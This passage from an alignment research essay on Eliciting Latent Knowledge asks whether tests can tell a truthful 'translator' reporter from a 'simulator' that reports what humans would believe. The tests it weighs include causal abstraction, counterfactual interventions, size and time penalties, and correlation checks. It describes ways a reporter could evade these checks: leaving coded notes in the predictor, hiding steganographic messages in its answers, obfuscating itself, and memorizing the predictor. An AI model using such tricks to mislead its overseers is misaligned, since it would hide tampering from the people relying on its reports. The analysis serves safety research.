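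During the theft, the AI's model has D = 0, T = 1 and V = 1. The translator gives D_H = 0 and V_H = 1, so the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it in place. Both values are correct, but the human's model rules out the combination. The simulator gives D_H = 1 and V_H = 1, which looks normal to the human. It can never produce a combination that the human's model rules out, because it gets its answers by reasoning within that model. So if we penalize a reporter for contradicting the human's model, we penalize the translator during the theft, the one case where we need it.

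Adding interventions helps only a little. In each of the vault's four states, we can do nothing, remove the diamond or put one in, which gives twelve tests. The translator and the simulator both fail two of these, removing the diamond in each of the two states with a screen. The translator also fails a third, the theft with no intervention.

Commutation compares the AI's model with the human's, and neither side includes the world itself. Simmons (2025) makes this explicit in *Heads or Tails*, which uses the same mathematics to define when a language model successfully imitates something like a coin toss. Simmons includes the coin's true causal structure in the set-up, but the condition for success leaves it out and compares the language model's behaviour with the observer's model of the coin, using the observer's own way of interpreting the outputs. If an observer wrongly believes that a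 two-headed coin is fair, a language model that answers "heads" half the time meets the condition for that observer.

Abram Demski, who also won an ELK prize, anticipated that people's causal beliefs might be wrong. *ELK Thought Dump* suggests representing the human's uncertainty as several causal models, each with a probability, and averaging the penalty for mismatches over them. A reporter whose story fits only improbable models would then be suspect. On the same twelve vault tests, the translator has no failures under the model with F_H, and the simulator has two. If the human gives probability p to that model and 1 − p to the model without F_H, the translator averages 3(1 − p) failures and the simulator averages 2. The translator therefore does better only if p is above one third, though the exact threshold depends on which tests we include and how we weight them. Averaging can't protect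 a translator if its story is true but the human considers it very unlikely.

It is less clear how often people would lack a variable like F_H altogether. Christiano points out that people can usually represent something like "something is weird with Alice that's causing her to cough" without knowing about bacteria. Similarly, an owner who knows nothing about screens can probably still imagine that something is wrong with the camera. One broad variable like this makes the translator's answer possible again, though the human may have only vague expectations about how it behaves.

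### Who decides which interventions match

In the table, we assume that do(D = 0) in the AI's model corresponds to do(D_H = 0) in the human's. To justify this, we need to know that D is the part of the AI's model that represents the diamond, but the translator was supposed to identify that part.

Christiano's own objection to the proposal applies when training has to learn f′ together with the map. The simulator can then satisfy the condition for "take the diamond away" by learning an f′ that makes the vault look empty. If the diamond is behind a screen, this f′ removes both, and c* maps the result to zeros. Mapping first gives a diamond and a working camera, and removing the diamond in the human's model also gives zeros. The two routes agree, so this case no longer exposes the simulator.

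The mathematical literature doesn't settle the matter either. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) introduced the general form of the commutation condition, calling it *exact transformation*. According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the original definition requires only that some suitable matching of interventions exists, whereas theirs tests a particular one. They consider this difference inessential, but it can be decisive for telling c from c*, because a matching chosen to make the condition hold may suit the simulator. The 2017 paper also leaves open how to choose among a model's exact transformations.

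Beckers and Halpern remove this freedom by letting the map on states determine which interventions correspond, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) keeps their rule. But under this rule, do(D = 0) doesn't rule out the simulator. Fixing D = 0 leaves T and V open, so the compatible settings include some with a picture and some without. The rounded simulator maps them to exactly two human states, one with a diamond, a working camera and a picture, and one with none of these. No intervention on the human's variables allows just those two states, so do(D = 0) has no counterpart and isn't tested. The remaining interventions, such as do(V = 1), all commute with the simulator.

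A separate requirement does rule out the rounded simulator. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues require the map on states to be *surjective*, which means that every setting of the coarse model's variables must come from some setting of the detailed model's. The human's three variables have eight settings, and the rounded simulator reaches only two. No state of the AI's model makes the simulator answer that the diamond is gone, the camera is misleading and the picture looks normal, which is the translator's answer for the theft. So we could require the reporter to be able to describe every situation the human can describe, without first deciding which interventions match. This works only if the human's model includes the situation, and a reporter might still produce the description without translating anything.

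### Separate clusters

Constructive abstraction also requires each human variable to have its own separate cluster. The translator meets this requirement in the small vault, but the simulator doesn't, because it reads both D_H and V_H from the same variable, V.

The test excludes the simulator only if the human's model has V_H as well as D_H. People who care about diamonds and not pictures might leave out V_H, and F_H with it. If D_H is the only human variable, the simulator can use V as its cluster and drop D and T. Then do(V = 1) corresponds to do(D_H = 1), and everything commutes. The simulator passes as a flawless abstraction, even though its variable labelled "diamond" is really the picture. The translator passes too, so the test can't distinguish them. It is therefore worth keeping the picture among the human's variables even if nobody has questions about it.

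Keeping V_H isn't always enough, because a reporter can work out the picture from its causes instead of reading it from V. In the human's model without F_H, where V_H = D_H, suppose D_H draws on the cluster {D, T} and takes the value "D or T", while V_H draws on V. The clusters don't overlap, and since V = D or T, the picture depends on this D_H exactly as the human expects. This map gives the simulator's answers as long as nobody tampers with the picture itself, and it commutes with every intervention that fixes a whole cluster.

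The revealing intervention, do(D = 0) with the screen left up, doesn't count because it fixes only D, not the whole cluster {D, T}. The same rule is sensible in the election example, where a model of voting groups needs no counterpart for a single changed vote, but here it permits a map that counts a screen as a diamond. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* proposes a stricter rule, which also requires each mechanism in the coarse model to match a combination of mechanisms in the detailed one. This map also meets that requirement, because the human's rule "the picture appears if there is a diamond" matches the AI's rule "the picture appears if there is a diamond or a screen".

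Interventions can fail to rule out a map of this kind even when the human does have F_H. Suppose the AI's model also contains a fault N that people know about, which makes the camera show a diamond, so that V = D or T or N. Let D_H be "D or T", let F_H be N, and let V_H be V. The clusters are again separate, every intervention on a whole cluster commutes, and the map now reaches all eight settings of the human's variables. It also agrees with correct human answers about ordinary scenes and the familiar fault, so it translates where people understand what is going on, but it treats the unfamiliar trick as a diamond. To exclude it, we would have to insist that removing D alone counts as removing the diamond, which brings back the problem of matching interventions.

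Requiring separate clusters may also be too strict for real neural networks, which often spread one fact over many neurons and use each neuron for several facts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a small example in which two variables store two binary inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. Together the variables contain all the information about the inputs, but changing either variable disturbs both inputs. If a predictor stored D and T this way, no single neuron would represent the diamond, and the translator would fail a test based on clusters of neurons.

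Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore define *abstraction-under-translation*. The first step redescribes the detailed model in new variables, using a one-to-one function so that no information is lost. The second step groups the new variables into clusters. In one case they report, a network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, with the objects matching in both pairs or differing in both. Researchers found no clusters of neurons that corresponded to the comparison within each pair, but they found these comparisons after rotating the space of a hidden layer.

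Even with this extra freedom, the small vault with all three human variables still rules out the rounded simulator. Three human variables need three clusters with at least two values each. These use up all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings of the AI's model, so the whole map has to be one-to-one. The simulator sends three of the AI's states to the same human state, so no redescription can produce it.

This counting argument no longer applies to a large network, because it has far more capacity. If any redescription is allowed, nearly any network can count as carrying out any algorithm with the same inputs and outputs. A simulator may then return as part of a human model that predicts the right pictures for the wrong reasons. How far the simulator is excluded depends on which redescriptions are allowed.

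Geiger, Harding and Icard accept even the unrestricted notion as an account of what it is to carry out a computation, but they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the system does on new inputs. They expect this from variables native to how the system works, not from contrived ones. That would count against a simulator that exists only under a bizarre redescription, but not against one that reads the predicted picture. The predictor was trained to produce that picture, so the picture is about as native to it as a variable can be.

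For Geiger, Harding and Icard, part of a system can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. We can describe the cluster {D, T} as a perfect representation of "diamond or screen", or as a representation of "diamond" that is wrong during thefts. An exact commutation test favours the first description. They observe that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate abstraction, perhaps because it is simpler or predicts better. So the test can't by itself show that "diamond" was the intended meaning.

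### Reporters that make the changes themselves

The ELK contest also produced a proposal by Demski, who tries to get the matching of interventions from the reporter itself. Demski considers two descriptions to correspond when changes in one have consequences that mirror those of the matching changes in the other.

*ELK Thought Dump* first considers looking for this correspondence in the predictor's computation. In a computer model of a hurricane, much as in a scale model, changing the air pressure at one point has effects that resemble those in a real storm. If all modelling were like this, we could find the predictor's thoughts about a hurricane by looking for computations with the right pattern of causes and effects.

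But much reasoning doesn't run from cause to effect. A system that infers yesterday's events from today's evidence computes the cause after the effect. Demski gives the example of a Bayes net, which can be run forwards, sampling causes and then their effects, or used for inference by repeatedly revising guesses about all its variables. Only the forward run has the causal pattern of the thing it models. So intervening on an activation in a network isn't necessarily the same as intervening on the event it represents.

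Demski's revised proposal asks more of the reporter. Besides answering questions, it must be able to alter the predictor so that the predictor reasons as if some answer had been different. The Alignment Research Center describes the procedure in these steps:

1. Take a scene and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a counterfactual of the form "what if the answer to question Q had been A?", either at random or by asking the person.
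3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give answer A to question Q.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what was changed.
5. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state, and have the person judge whether the answers are plausible.

Demski adds that the reporter must answer each question separately by examining the predictor, without being told which counterfactual it is in or what it answered before.

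An intervention can give the person information that the picture doesn't show, which is a problem for a simulator. Suppose a person starts with an ordinary scene in the small vault and asks what would follow if the diamond were gone and the picture still looked normal. A reporter that translates can set D = 0 and T = 1, and then answer correctly that the camera is misleading. The simulator can't set up this scene, because its answers depend only on the picture, and no picture both looks normal and makes a person conclude that the diamond is gone. If someone else sets up the scene, the simulator will still report a diamond, which the person knows is false. The method uses the coverage that the simulator lacks, and people can judge the answers because they chose the situation themselves.

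ARC gave the proposal a prize because it thought the proposal got past all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC then added two more. The first is that the change in step 3 may be impractical. This change is easiest if each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables, but a predictor might keep a list of claims in some internal language and store each one wherever there was room. The location of the fact about the diamond could then depend on what else the predictor recorded, and in what order. Changing only that fact would be hard even for a reporter that translated perfectly.

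The other counterexample, which *ELK Thought Dump* also describes, is a reporter that leaves itself notes. It monitors a particular part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human who sees the picture. If someone has tampered with the signal, the reporter interprets the tampering as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a human who sees the picture and has been told this.

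Earlier, g(ω) stood for what the human concludes from observation ω. If g(ω, n) is what the human concludes after also being told n, this reporter computes

g(O′(s′), n(s′))

where n(s′) is the note it finds in the predictor's state. When there is no note, this is the ordinary simulator. With suitable notes it can describe any situation the human can imagine, so it also satisfies the demand for coverage. Writing a short note may be a much smaller change than constructing a convincing theft, so step 3 will select the note. The answers that follow will seem plausible to people, because the reporter gets them from the human's own model. But a real thief leaves no note in the predictor, so during a real theft the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

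Demski points out that this reporter would look suspicious because it always checks the same place, whatever the question, and asks whether detecting this could repair the proposal. A reporter could avoid such a check by spreading its notes over many parts of the predictor. Adding a little random noise after each change might erase the notes, but a reporter could repeat them often enough that they survive. The noise could also disturb a genuine change and so penalize the translator.

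One could also have one reporter make the change and a different one answer the questions. The second reporter wouldn't automatically be able to read the first one's code, so a simulator in that position would have to answer from the picture alone. This would fail if separately trained reporters tended to arrive at the same code, or if the second learned to decipher the first one's. A wrong answer also wouldn't show which reporter had failed, because the first may not have made the change properly. Penalizing both would still favour pairs of translators, but it would also reward any pair that learned to communicate through a code.

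## The view that limits on the map can separate them

Perhaps we could limit the reporter's size, its computation or what it can read, so that the translator fits within the limit and the simulator doesn't. The translator has less to infer, because the predictor has usually worked out what happens to the diamond on the way to predicting the video. The translator only has to find that fact and restate it, while the ordinary simulator starts from the predicted video and has to infer everything else. A reporter that leaves itself notes does even more work, since it has to write in a code, decode it and then run the human's inference on the result.

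In practice, such a limit is usually a *regularizer*, an extra term in the training loss. If L(r) measures how badly a reporter r answers the training questions and R(r) is the penalty, training minimizes

L(r) + λR(r)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. When the human answers contain no errors, the two maps have the same L, so the translator beats the simulator whenever R(c) < R(c*). If the simulator gains something by copying human errors, the translator's advantage in R, multiplied by λ, has to exceed that gain.

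Christiano and colleagues tried several penalties of this kind and looked for a predictor that would defeat each one. They wanted a penalty that works however the predictor reasons, so a counterexample had to be possible but didn't have to be likely.

### Size, and the Game of Life

One option is to penalize the reporter's complexity, for instance by the sum of its squared parameters. The simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world and a way to do inference in it. The translator needs a recipe for recognising each human concept in the predictor's model, but it doesn't need to model how robbers behave around cameras, because the predictor already does. The difference in complexity should be even larger if we train a reporter for a single question. A translator that only locates diamonds needs very few recipes, while a simulator still needs most of the human's model to interpret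 the video.

But the simulator's size depends only on the human's model, while the translator's recipes can get longer as the predictor gets more complicated. For example, the recipe for counting the people in a room may be short if the predictor models the world as rigid bodies, longer if it uses molecules, and longer still if it uses atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this sequence realistic, but they think translation may already be complex for existing neural networks, whose workings look complicated.

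They give a precise example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block.

The predictor has learned the true rules. It starts with a probability distribution over possible histories of the grid, discards the histories that don't match the counts so far, and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. It then uses the histories that are left to predict future counts.

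The human thinks in objects instead of cells. One kind of object has a count of 4 and stays still. Another has a count of 5 and moves diagonally, and a third has a count of 13 and moves straight across the grid at twice the speed. The human labels anything too confusing to classify as "active" or "stable" and has rough rules for these regions, for example that an active region emits a diagonal mover on 2% of steps. The human's inference has the same form as the predictor's, but it runs over histories of objects.

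Every question asks for the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time. The two reporters compute the answer as follows:

- The translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object, searches each of the predictor's histories for that pattern at that place and time, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it.
- The simulator extracts the counts from each of the predictor's histories, runs the human's inference on those counts, and finds the probability the human would give to the object being there. It then averages these probabilities, weighting each history by the predictor's probability for it.

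Now suppose the objects get bigger, so that one covers n cells. The translator has to store the whole pattern, which takes about n bits if the pattern has no regularities. The simulator stores only what the human knows about the object, such as its count and speed, and a count of up to n takes about log₂ n bits. Suppose the rest of the human's model takes 10,000 bits. For an object of 100 cells, the translator needs 100 bits and the simulator about 10,007. For an object of a million cells, the translator needs a million bits and the simulator about 10,020.

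The translator's computation time also grows in proportion to n, because it has to compare every cell. Christiano and colleagues assume that the human's observations become coarser as objects grow, so the difficulty of checking them against possible histories of objects grows more slowly than n. They also assume that extracting the counts takes the reporter little computation. Counting requires looking at every cell, but the predictor already has to do this to predict what the human will see, so the reporter can reuse the result.

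The argument about size depends on the patterns being hard to describe. If a simple process generates a million-cell pattern, the translator can store the process instead and run it when needed. That makes the translator smaller but slower, so it may not help if we penalize both size and running time.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up of a week's work with Christiano, describes how the simulator's answers could go wrong in such a world. The humans in its example distinguish "still life", which doesn't change, from "soup", which changes chaotically. They build thick walls of still life to protect the path of a glider, a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. An adversary turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell count so that it looks like still life. The translator reports soup, while the simulator reports that the wall is intact.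 If the patterns are large enough, a penalty on size or time favours the simulator.

### Computation time

In less extreme cases, a penalty on time looks more promising than one on size. The simulator may have to do inference across the human's entire model to answer a single question, while the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done.

If the predictor is large enough, even looking up answers in it is slow. With 10¹³ variables in its model, answering almost any question might require reading a great many of them. But the simulator's time, unlike its size, isn't fixed, because inference can be arbitrarily hard. For example, recovering an encrypted message can take longer than anyone could wait. If the training questions were very hard to answer from the video but the predictor had already found the answers, the translator would still be faster, however large the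 predictor became.

Such questions are hard to find. If the predictor hasn't decrypted the message either, the translator can't answer any better than the simulator. If people can answer confidently from the video, the inference probably isn't very hard, and the simulator can do it too. There must also be no easier way to speed up the simulator than to start translating. Christiano and colleagues found no dataset that meets these conditions, but they couldn't rule one out, and they thought this penalty more promising than the one on size.

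### Reading the predictor early

The predictor computes the video last. The translator can read the diamond's location earlier, but the simulator needs the video or enough of the computation to know what the video will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing the reporter for all the computation that goes into the parts of the predictor it reads. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation without penalty.

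Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and the screen tears after the robber has left. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator cannot answer until the predictor has worked out whether the tear will show on video.

The human's belief can also become predictable before the diamond's fate does. Suppose the robber first tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, it is clear that the human will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. To answer as early as possible, a reporter can stop when it finds good evidence either that the diamond will be safe or that the human will believe so. It then stops at the tampering and answers "safe". If this shortcut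 ever saves time on the training scenes, where it causes no errors, training can favour it.

A reporter that uses shortcuts may still translate in many scenes and take a shortcut only when it saves time. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties could force even a bad reporter to contain a translator along with its shortcuts. One could then try to learn the translator and the shortcuts as separate parts, and leave out the shortcuts when answering real questions.

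Several entries in the ELK contest limited the reporter's inputs in other ways, and the Alignment Research Center found similar problems with them. If the reporter can choose which variables to read for each scene, it may need fewer to predict what the human will believe than to determine what is true. If it must always read the same few variables, it may miss the diamond whenever the predictor stores information about it elsewhere. One could also give many reporters random subsets of the variables, so that some might be able to translate but not simulate. This fails if simulation needs far fewer variables than translation, because almost any subset large enough for translation would also allow simulation.

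Other entries compressed the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer people's questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. The shortest such summary might be the human's beliefs, since these leave out everything that means nothing to the human. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether a compressor could find that summary with a realistic amount of computation, but thought the method made a bad reporter's job harder.

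### Tying the reporter to one predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might tell whether there is a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and its answers would be nonsense if the predictor were slightly different. The simulator reads only the observations, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalizing a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

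They justify this by counting the bits needed to describe the predictor and the reporter together. A translator may be long, but if we already know the human's model, we can also learn a lot about the predictor from the translator, so the predictor needs fewer additional bits. For example, suppose the predictor takes 1,000 bits, the translator 500 and the simulator 100, and that the translator provides 450 of the predictor's bits. The predictor and translator together then take 500 + 550 = 1,050 bits, while the predictor and simulator take 1,100.

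Counting every predictor isn't feasible, so the proposed algorithm searches for the simplest one that gives plausible answers with the same reporter. The penalty is the reporter's complexity plus how much more complex the real predictor is than this alternative.

A bad reporter can get around this by memorizing the predictor. Before answering, it checks a random piece of the predictor against its stored copy. If they match, it simulates the human; otherwise, it answers with nonsense. This reporter works with only one predictor and takes hardly any extra time, but it needs enough parameters to store the copy.

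A predictor's description can be short even when the predictor is enormous. The rules of the Game of Life take up a few lines but apply to any number of cells. If the predictor in the illustration took only 50 bits to describe, a translator could save at most 50, so it would still need 500 in total. A simulator that memorized the predictor would need about 150. A predictor of this kind could therefore make this penalty fail, along with the penalties on size and time.

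However, a predictor needs more than laws. It also needs information about the existence of people and what they are like, which can't be described in a few lines. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because both reporters reveal equally well how people answer questions, but they don't consider the matter settled.

Two contest entries also penalized reporters that could easily be changed to work with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could be an obfuscated program, so that adapting it would take more effort than writing a simulator from scratch. Obfuscation adds some complexity, but the obfuscated reporter might still be simpler than a translator.

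Another group of entries limited how much the reporter changes as the predictor improves. With a very simple predictor, translation might be the easiest way to answer. If the predictor then improves in small steps, updating the translator each time might remain easier than replacing it with a simulator. But a predictor can start using a completely new method. In the Game of Life, it might go from tracking gliders to updating cells. Even if the new method has little influence at first, the translator immediately needs a complete new mapping from that method to human concepts. It may be easier to keep the old translator and add a simulator for whatever the new method predicts.

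The penalties can still be useful in practice despite these counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A single reporter that translates would be enough to flag the plan.

### Requiring useful answers

We can also constrain the content of the reporter's answers. Rewarding answers that vary isn't enough, because a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the situations the human considers possible (see the previous section).

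This reporter needs only slightly more resources than the simulator, so it also needs fewer than the translator whenever the simulator needs far fewer. Different predictor states can lead to different answers, so someone with unlimited computing power could use the answers to narrow down the state. But the reporter's answer about whether the diamond is gone is effectively random, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know about the diamond.

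That suggests rewarding answers that another AI with limited computing power can use. Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar won an ELK prize for a version of this called a knowledge bottleneck. They divide the model into a reporter, which has the world model, and a second component, which has to predict the rest of the video by asking the reporter questions. They use reinforcement learning to train the second component to choose its questions. They also train the reporter on questions with human answers, to keep its replies close to ordinary language.

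Suppose the diamond is gone, the camera shows a fake screen, and the screen is about to fall. If the reporter translates, it reports that the camera is misleading, and the second component may then predict the empty vault. If the reporter simulates a person who has seen only the first part of the video, it answers that the diamond is there and the camera works, which leads to a bad prediction. The simulator should therefore do worse in scenes that require more than human understanding to predict.

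This works only if no other useful information gets through. The second component could ask what the input was and then make the prediction on its own. The reporter could also hide a message in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggest penalizing long or unpredictable answers, as well as questions and answers that don't sound human. In a discussion of the proposal, they agreed that this would discourage simple codes but not all codes.

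The Alignment Research Center describes a code that would be harder to prevent. The reporter makes up a world that fits everything people know and puts its message in the details they can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Avoiding questions about the moon wouldn't be enough, because people also can't check whether someone has tampered with the camera. The reporter may then use its answer about tampering to send part of the message, whether or not the answer is true.

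Having a person, rather than an AI, use the answers wouldn't help, because a person predicts the video better when given a story in which the world works as they expect, and the simulator produces such a story. Restricting the answers also makes the whole system predict worse than one without the bottleneck if human concepts leave out something that matters for prediction.

### Maps that invent what they find

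A powerful enough map can produce human variables from a model that doesn't contain them, so removing the limits on the map creates a problem even though those limits could exclude the translator.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for the kind of causal abstraction discussed in the previous section. They compare a neural network with an algorithm, which plays the role of the human's causal model. An *alignment map* redescribes each layer of the network in new variables, as in abstraction-under-translation, some of which stand for variables in the algorithm. To test the map, researchers replace the value of one of these variables with its value for another input, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and check whether the outputs still agree.

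If there is no restriction on the alignment map except that it loses no information, any algorithm counts as an abstraction of any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations produces that output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
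- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild for many networks. For instance, the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding errors. The theorem covers replacement values that some input could produce, which are the ones researchers normally test.

Roughly, the second assumption allows the map to identify the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variable from it. If someone then changes that variable, the third assumption guarantees that some activations produce the output the algorithm requires, and the map can select them. So the map can compute the whole algorithm itself, even if the network does nothing similar.

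Sutter and colleagues also tested this. In one task, a language model reads that two friends, Juana and Kristi, have found a mango, and must complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has an internal variable for the order in which the two names appear. The researchers trained nonlinear alignment maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task, the maps reached 100% agreement with the algorithm. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. On a simpler task with a small untrained network, the most complex maps reached over 80% agreement.

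A successful map therefore doesn't show that the variable was in the network. By the same reasoning, a powerful map might find "the diamond is in the vault" in a predictor that has learned nothing about diamonds, and the map would pass the intervention tests.

Testing the map on new kinds of input can expose some inventions. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, agreement on the test sentences was low, so the map had probably memorized facts about particular names. But this check requires knowing the right answers for the new inputs, and in the vault we don't know them for the thefts that matter.

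We could also return to simpler maps. On the largest Pythia model, linear maps agreed with the algorithm more as the model learned the task, while the most complex maps agreed almost perfectly throughout training. That makes the linear maps look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

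A follow-up, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for doubt by showing that even a linear map can connect unrelated parts of a network. This requires one direction in the activations that distinguishes two groups of inputs and another that changes the output. If these directions separate the groups and outputs clearly enough, a linear map can make the first direction appear to control the second. The paper also proves a similar result for rotations, a more restricted kind of linear map, under stricter assumptions.

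They first tested this with a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject takes a plural one. A slightly extended rotation made one Pythia model appear to follow it.

The other experiment tested a more plausible idea, that a language model adds 27 and 64 as people do, by carrying a one from the units to the tens. The researchers hadn't found a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B using rotations, but after adding a linear map on just two dimensions, they found one that seemed to work. However, removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need them. This isn't conclusive, because language models can compensate for missing parts. The model might also represent the carry nonlinearly, in a way this map couldn't find.

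The map in that experiment may have been powerful enough to invent a carry but too weak to find a real one. The same could happen with a reporter. A limit on the reporter's capacity helps only if it is high enough to allow translation and low enough to prevent invention, and there may be no such limit. Christiano and colleagues expect trouble when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's internals. A map that can compute such a function can easily make up the structure people are looking for.

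*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* gives two extreme examples of maps that satisfy the commutation condition without translating anything. The first maps every state of the AI's model to an empty grid, which the human correctly expects to stay empty. The second describes a world containing a computer that runs the AI's entire model. The human knows how computers behave, so their predictions about this one match what the AI's model does next. Limiting capacity might exclude the second map, but the first needs almost no capacity and fails only because it can't match people's answers to ordinary questions.

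In the 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Linear maps make sense if there is independent evidence that a network stores the relevant facts linearly. Without such evidence, researchers have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, with no principled way to choose the balance. Earlier researchers had the same difficulty with *probes*, small models that learn to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may memorize the answers instead of finding them in the network, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

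### Reporters that reason for themselves

With both the simulator and the invented variables, the map works out answers instead of reading them off. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that this is the underlying fault, and that imitating a human is only one example of it. A reporter could learn to answer the training questions by reasoning from the predictor's input in concepts that are nothing like a human's. But it would have learned this reasoning only from questions that people can answer, so there would be little reason to expect correct answers to harder ones. On this account, the reporter fails because it lacks the ability to answer, not because it tailors its answers to please people, and the remedy is a structure that makes it consult the predictor.

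If this is right, it is a mistake to look specifically for signs of human reasoning, as some contest entries did by testing whether another model could use the reporter's internals to predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample was again an obfuscated simulator, but a reporter that reasons in unfamiliar concepts might also pass the test without obfuscation. Penalties on size and time avoid this weakness because they apply to every kind of reasoning.

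However, a reporter can give the simulator's answers without doing the reasoning itself. A predictor that forecasts what people do needs to represent what they will believe, so it may already contain the human's belief that the diamond is safe. A reporter could read this belief off the predictor just as the translator reads off the diamond's location. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* mentions this possibility but sets it aside. Christiano and colleagues also give it little attention, since they expect a reporter that simulates people on its own to be harder to rule out. But limits on the reporter's own computation work less well against a reporter that only reads, because the translator and the simulator are then both lookups, and the human's belief may be easier to find than the diamond's location.

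## The view that statistical structure can separate them

A simulator's answers can look believable in every single scene but wrong when pooled over thousands of scenes. The pooled answers depend on both the predictor's model, which determines how often each picture appears, and the human's model, which determines what each picture means. If the models disagree about how likely the pictures are, the pooled answers can show patterns that neither model would produce by itself.

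Christiano and colleagues propose looking for such patterns and penalizing them. One example is the jump between nearly identical scenes that the continuity test also checks for. Their other example relies on correlations and doesn't require a measure of how similar two scenes are.

### Two explanations for one picture

A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. Over some range of action sequences, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. In the remaining 98% or so of cases, the camera shows the theft.

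Some of these action sequences share a harmless-looking feature, X. For instance, they might repeatedly access one memory location, which corrupts nearby memory and is the first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor has learned this, so given X it assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defence. A person can notice X but doesn't know what it does, and assigns 1% to each outcome. The probability that the diamond will look safe given X is therefore about 50% according to the predictor and about 2% according to the person.

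The translator reports the predictor's figures of 49% for tampering, 1% for the diamond being safe and 0.5% for both. Since 49% of 1% is about 0.5%, the two events are independent.

The simulator starts from the predicted videos, half of which look safe. A person who sees a safe-looking video considers two explanations, tampering and a safe diamond, and gives each about 50%. When the video shows the theft, the person rules out both. Over all scenes with X, the simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% and a safe diamond in about 25%. If these reports were independent, it would give both in about 6% of scenes. Christiano and colleagues put the rate at only 0.5%, but that is the rate for the safe-looking scenes alone. Over all scenes with X it is about 0.25%, which makes the gap wider.

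| Scenes with X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Simulator | 24.9% | 24.9% | 0.25% | 6.2% |

The anticorrelation arises because a successful defence and tampering are rival explanations for a safe-looking video. Seeing such a video raises the person's estimate of a successful defence from 1% to 50%, because something must explain the video. If the person then learns that there was tampering, that explains the video, and the estimate drops back to 1%.

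The predictor's own inferences follow the same rule, so an anticorrelation among safe-looking scenes is suspicious only if it doesn't cancel out over all the scenes. In scenes where the theft is visible, both events are absent, which raises the correlation. In the human's model, 98% of scenes are like that, exactly enough to make the events independent overall. Only about 50% of the predictor's scenes are, so some anticorrelation remains.

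A short calculation gives its size. Let t and d be the person's probabilities for tampering and for a successful defence given X, which the person treats as independent. Let u = t + d − td be the person's probability that the diamond looks safe, and q the predictor's. The simulator reports tampering with probability qt/u, a safe diamond with probability qd/u, and both with probability qtd/u. Dividing the last figure by the product of the other two gives

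P(both) / (P(tampering) × P(safe)) = u/q

Here u is 1.99% and q is 49.5%, so the two events occur together about one twenty-fifth as often as they would if they were independent. When people predict a safe-looking video more often than the predictor does, the ratio exceeds 1 and the correlation is positive. For example, if people gave each event a 50% chance and the predictor predicted a safe-looking video only 2% of the time, the simulator would report both events 37.5 times as often as it would if they were independent.

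### Turning the pattern into a penalty

To apply the check in this example, Christiano and colleagues run the predictor on many inputs and ask the reporter four yes-or-no questions about each one: whether X holds, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. They count how often the reporter gives each of the sixteen combinations of answers. The counts show whether people over- or underestimate the chance of a safe-looking video given X, and therefore which sign of correlation would point to a simulator. Training then penalizes correlations with that sign.

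The reporter has to give probabilities, or answer at random in proportion to them. If the person thought tampering slightly more likely than a successful defence, a simulator that always gave the most probable explanation would report tampering and no successful defence in every safe-looking scene, and there would be no correlation.

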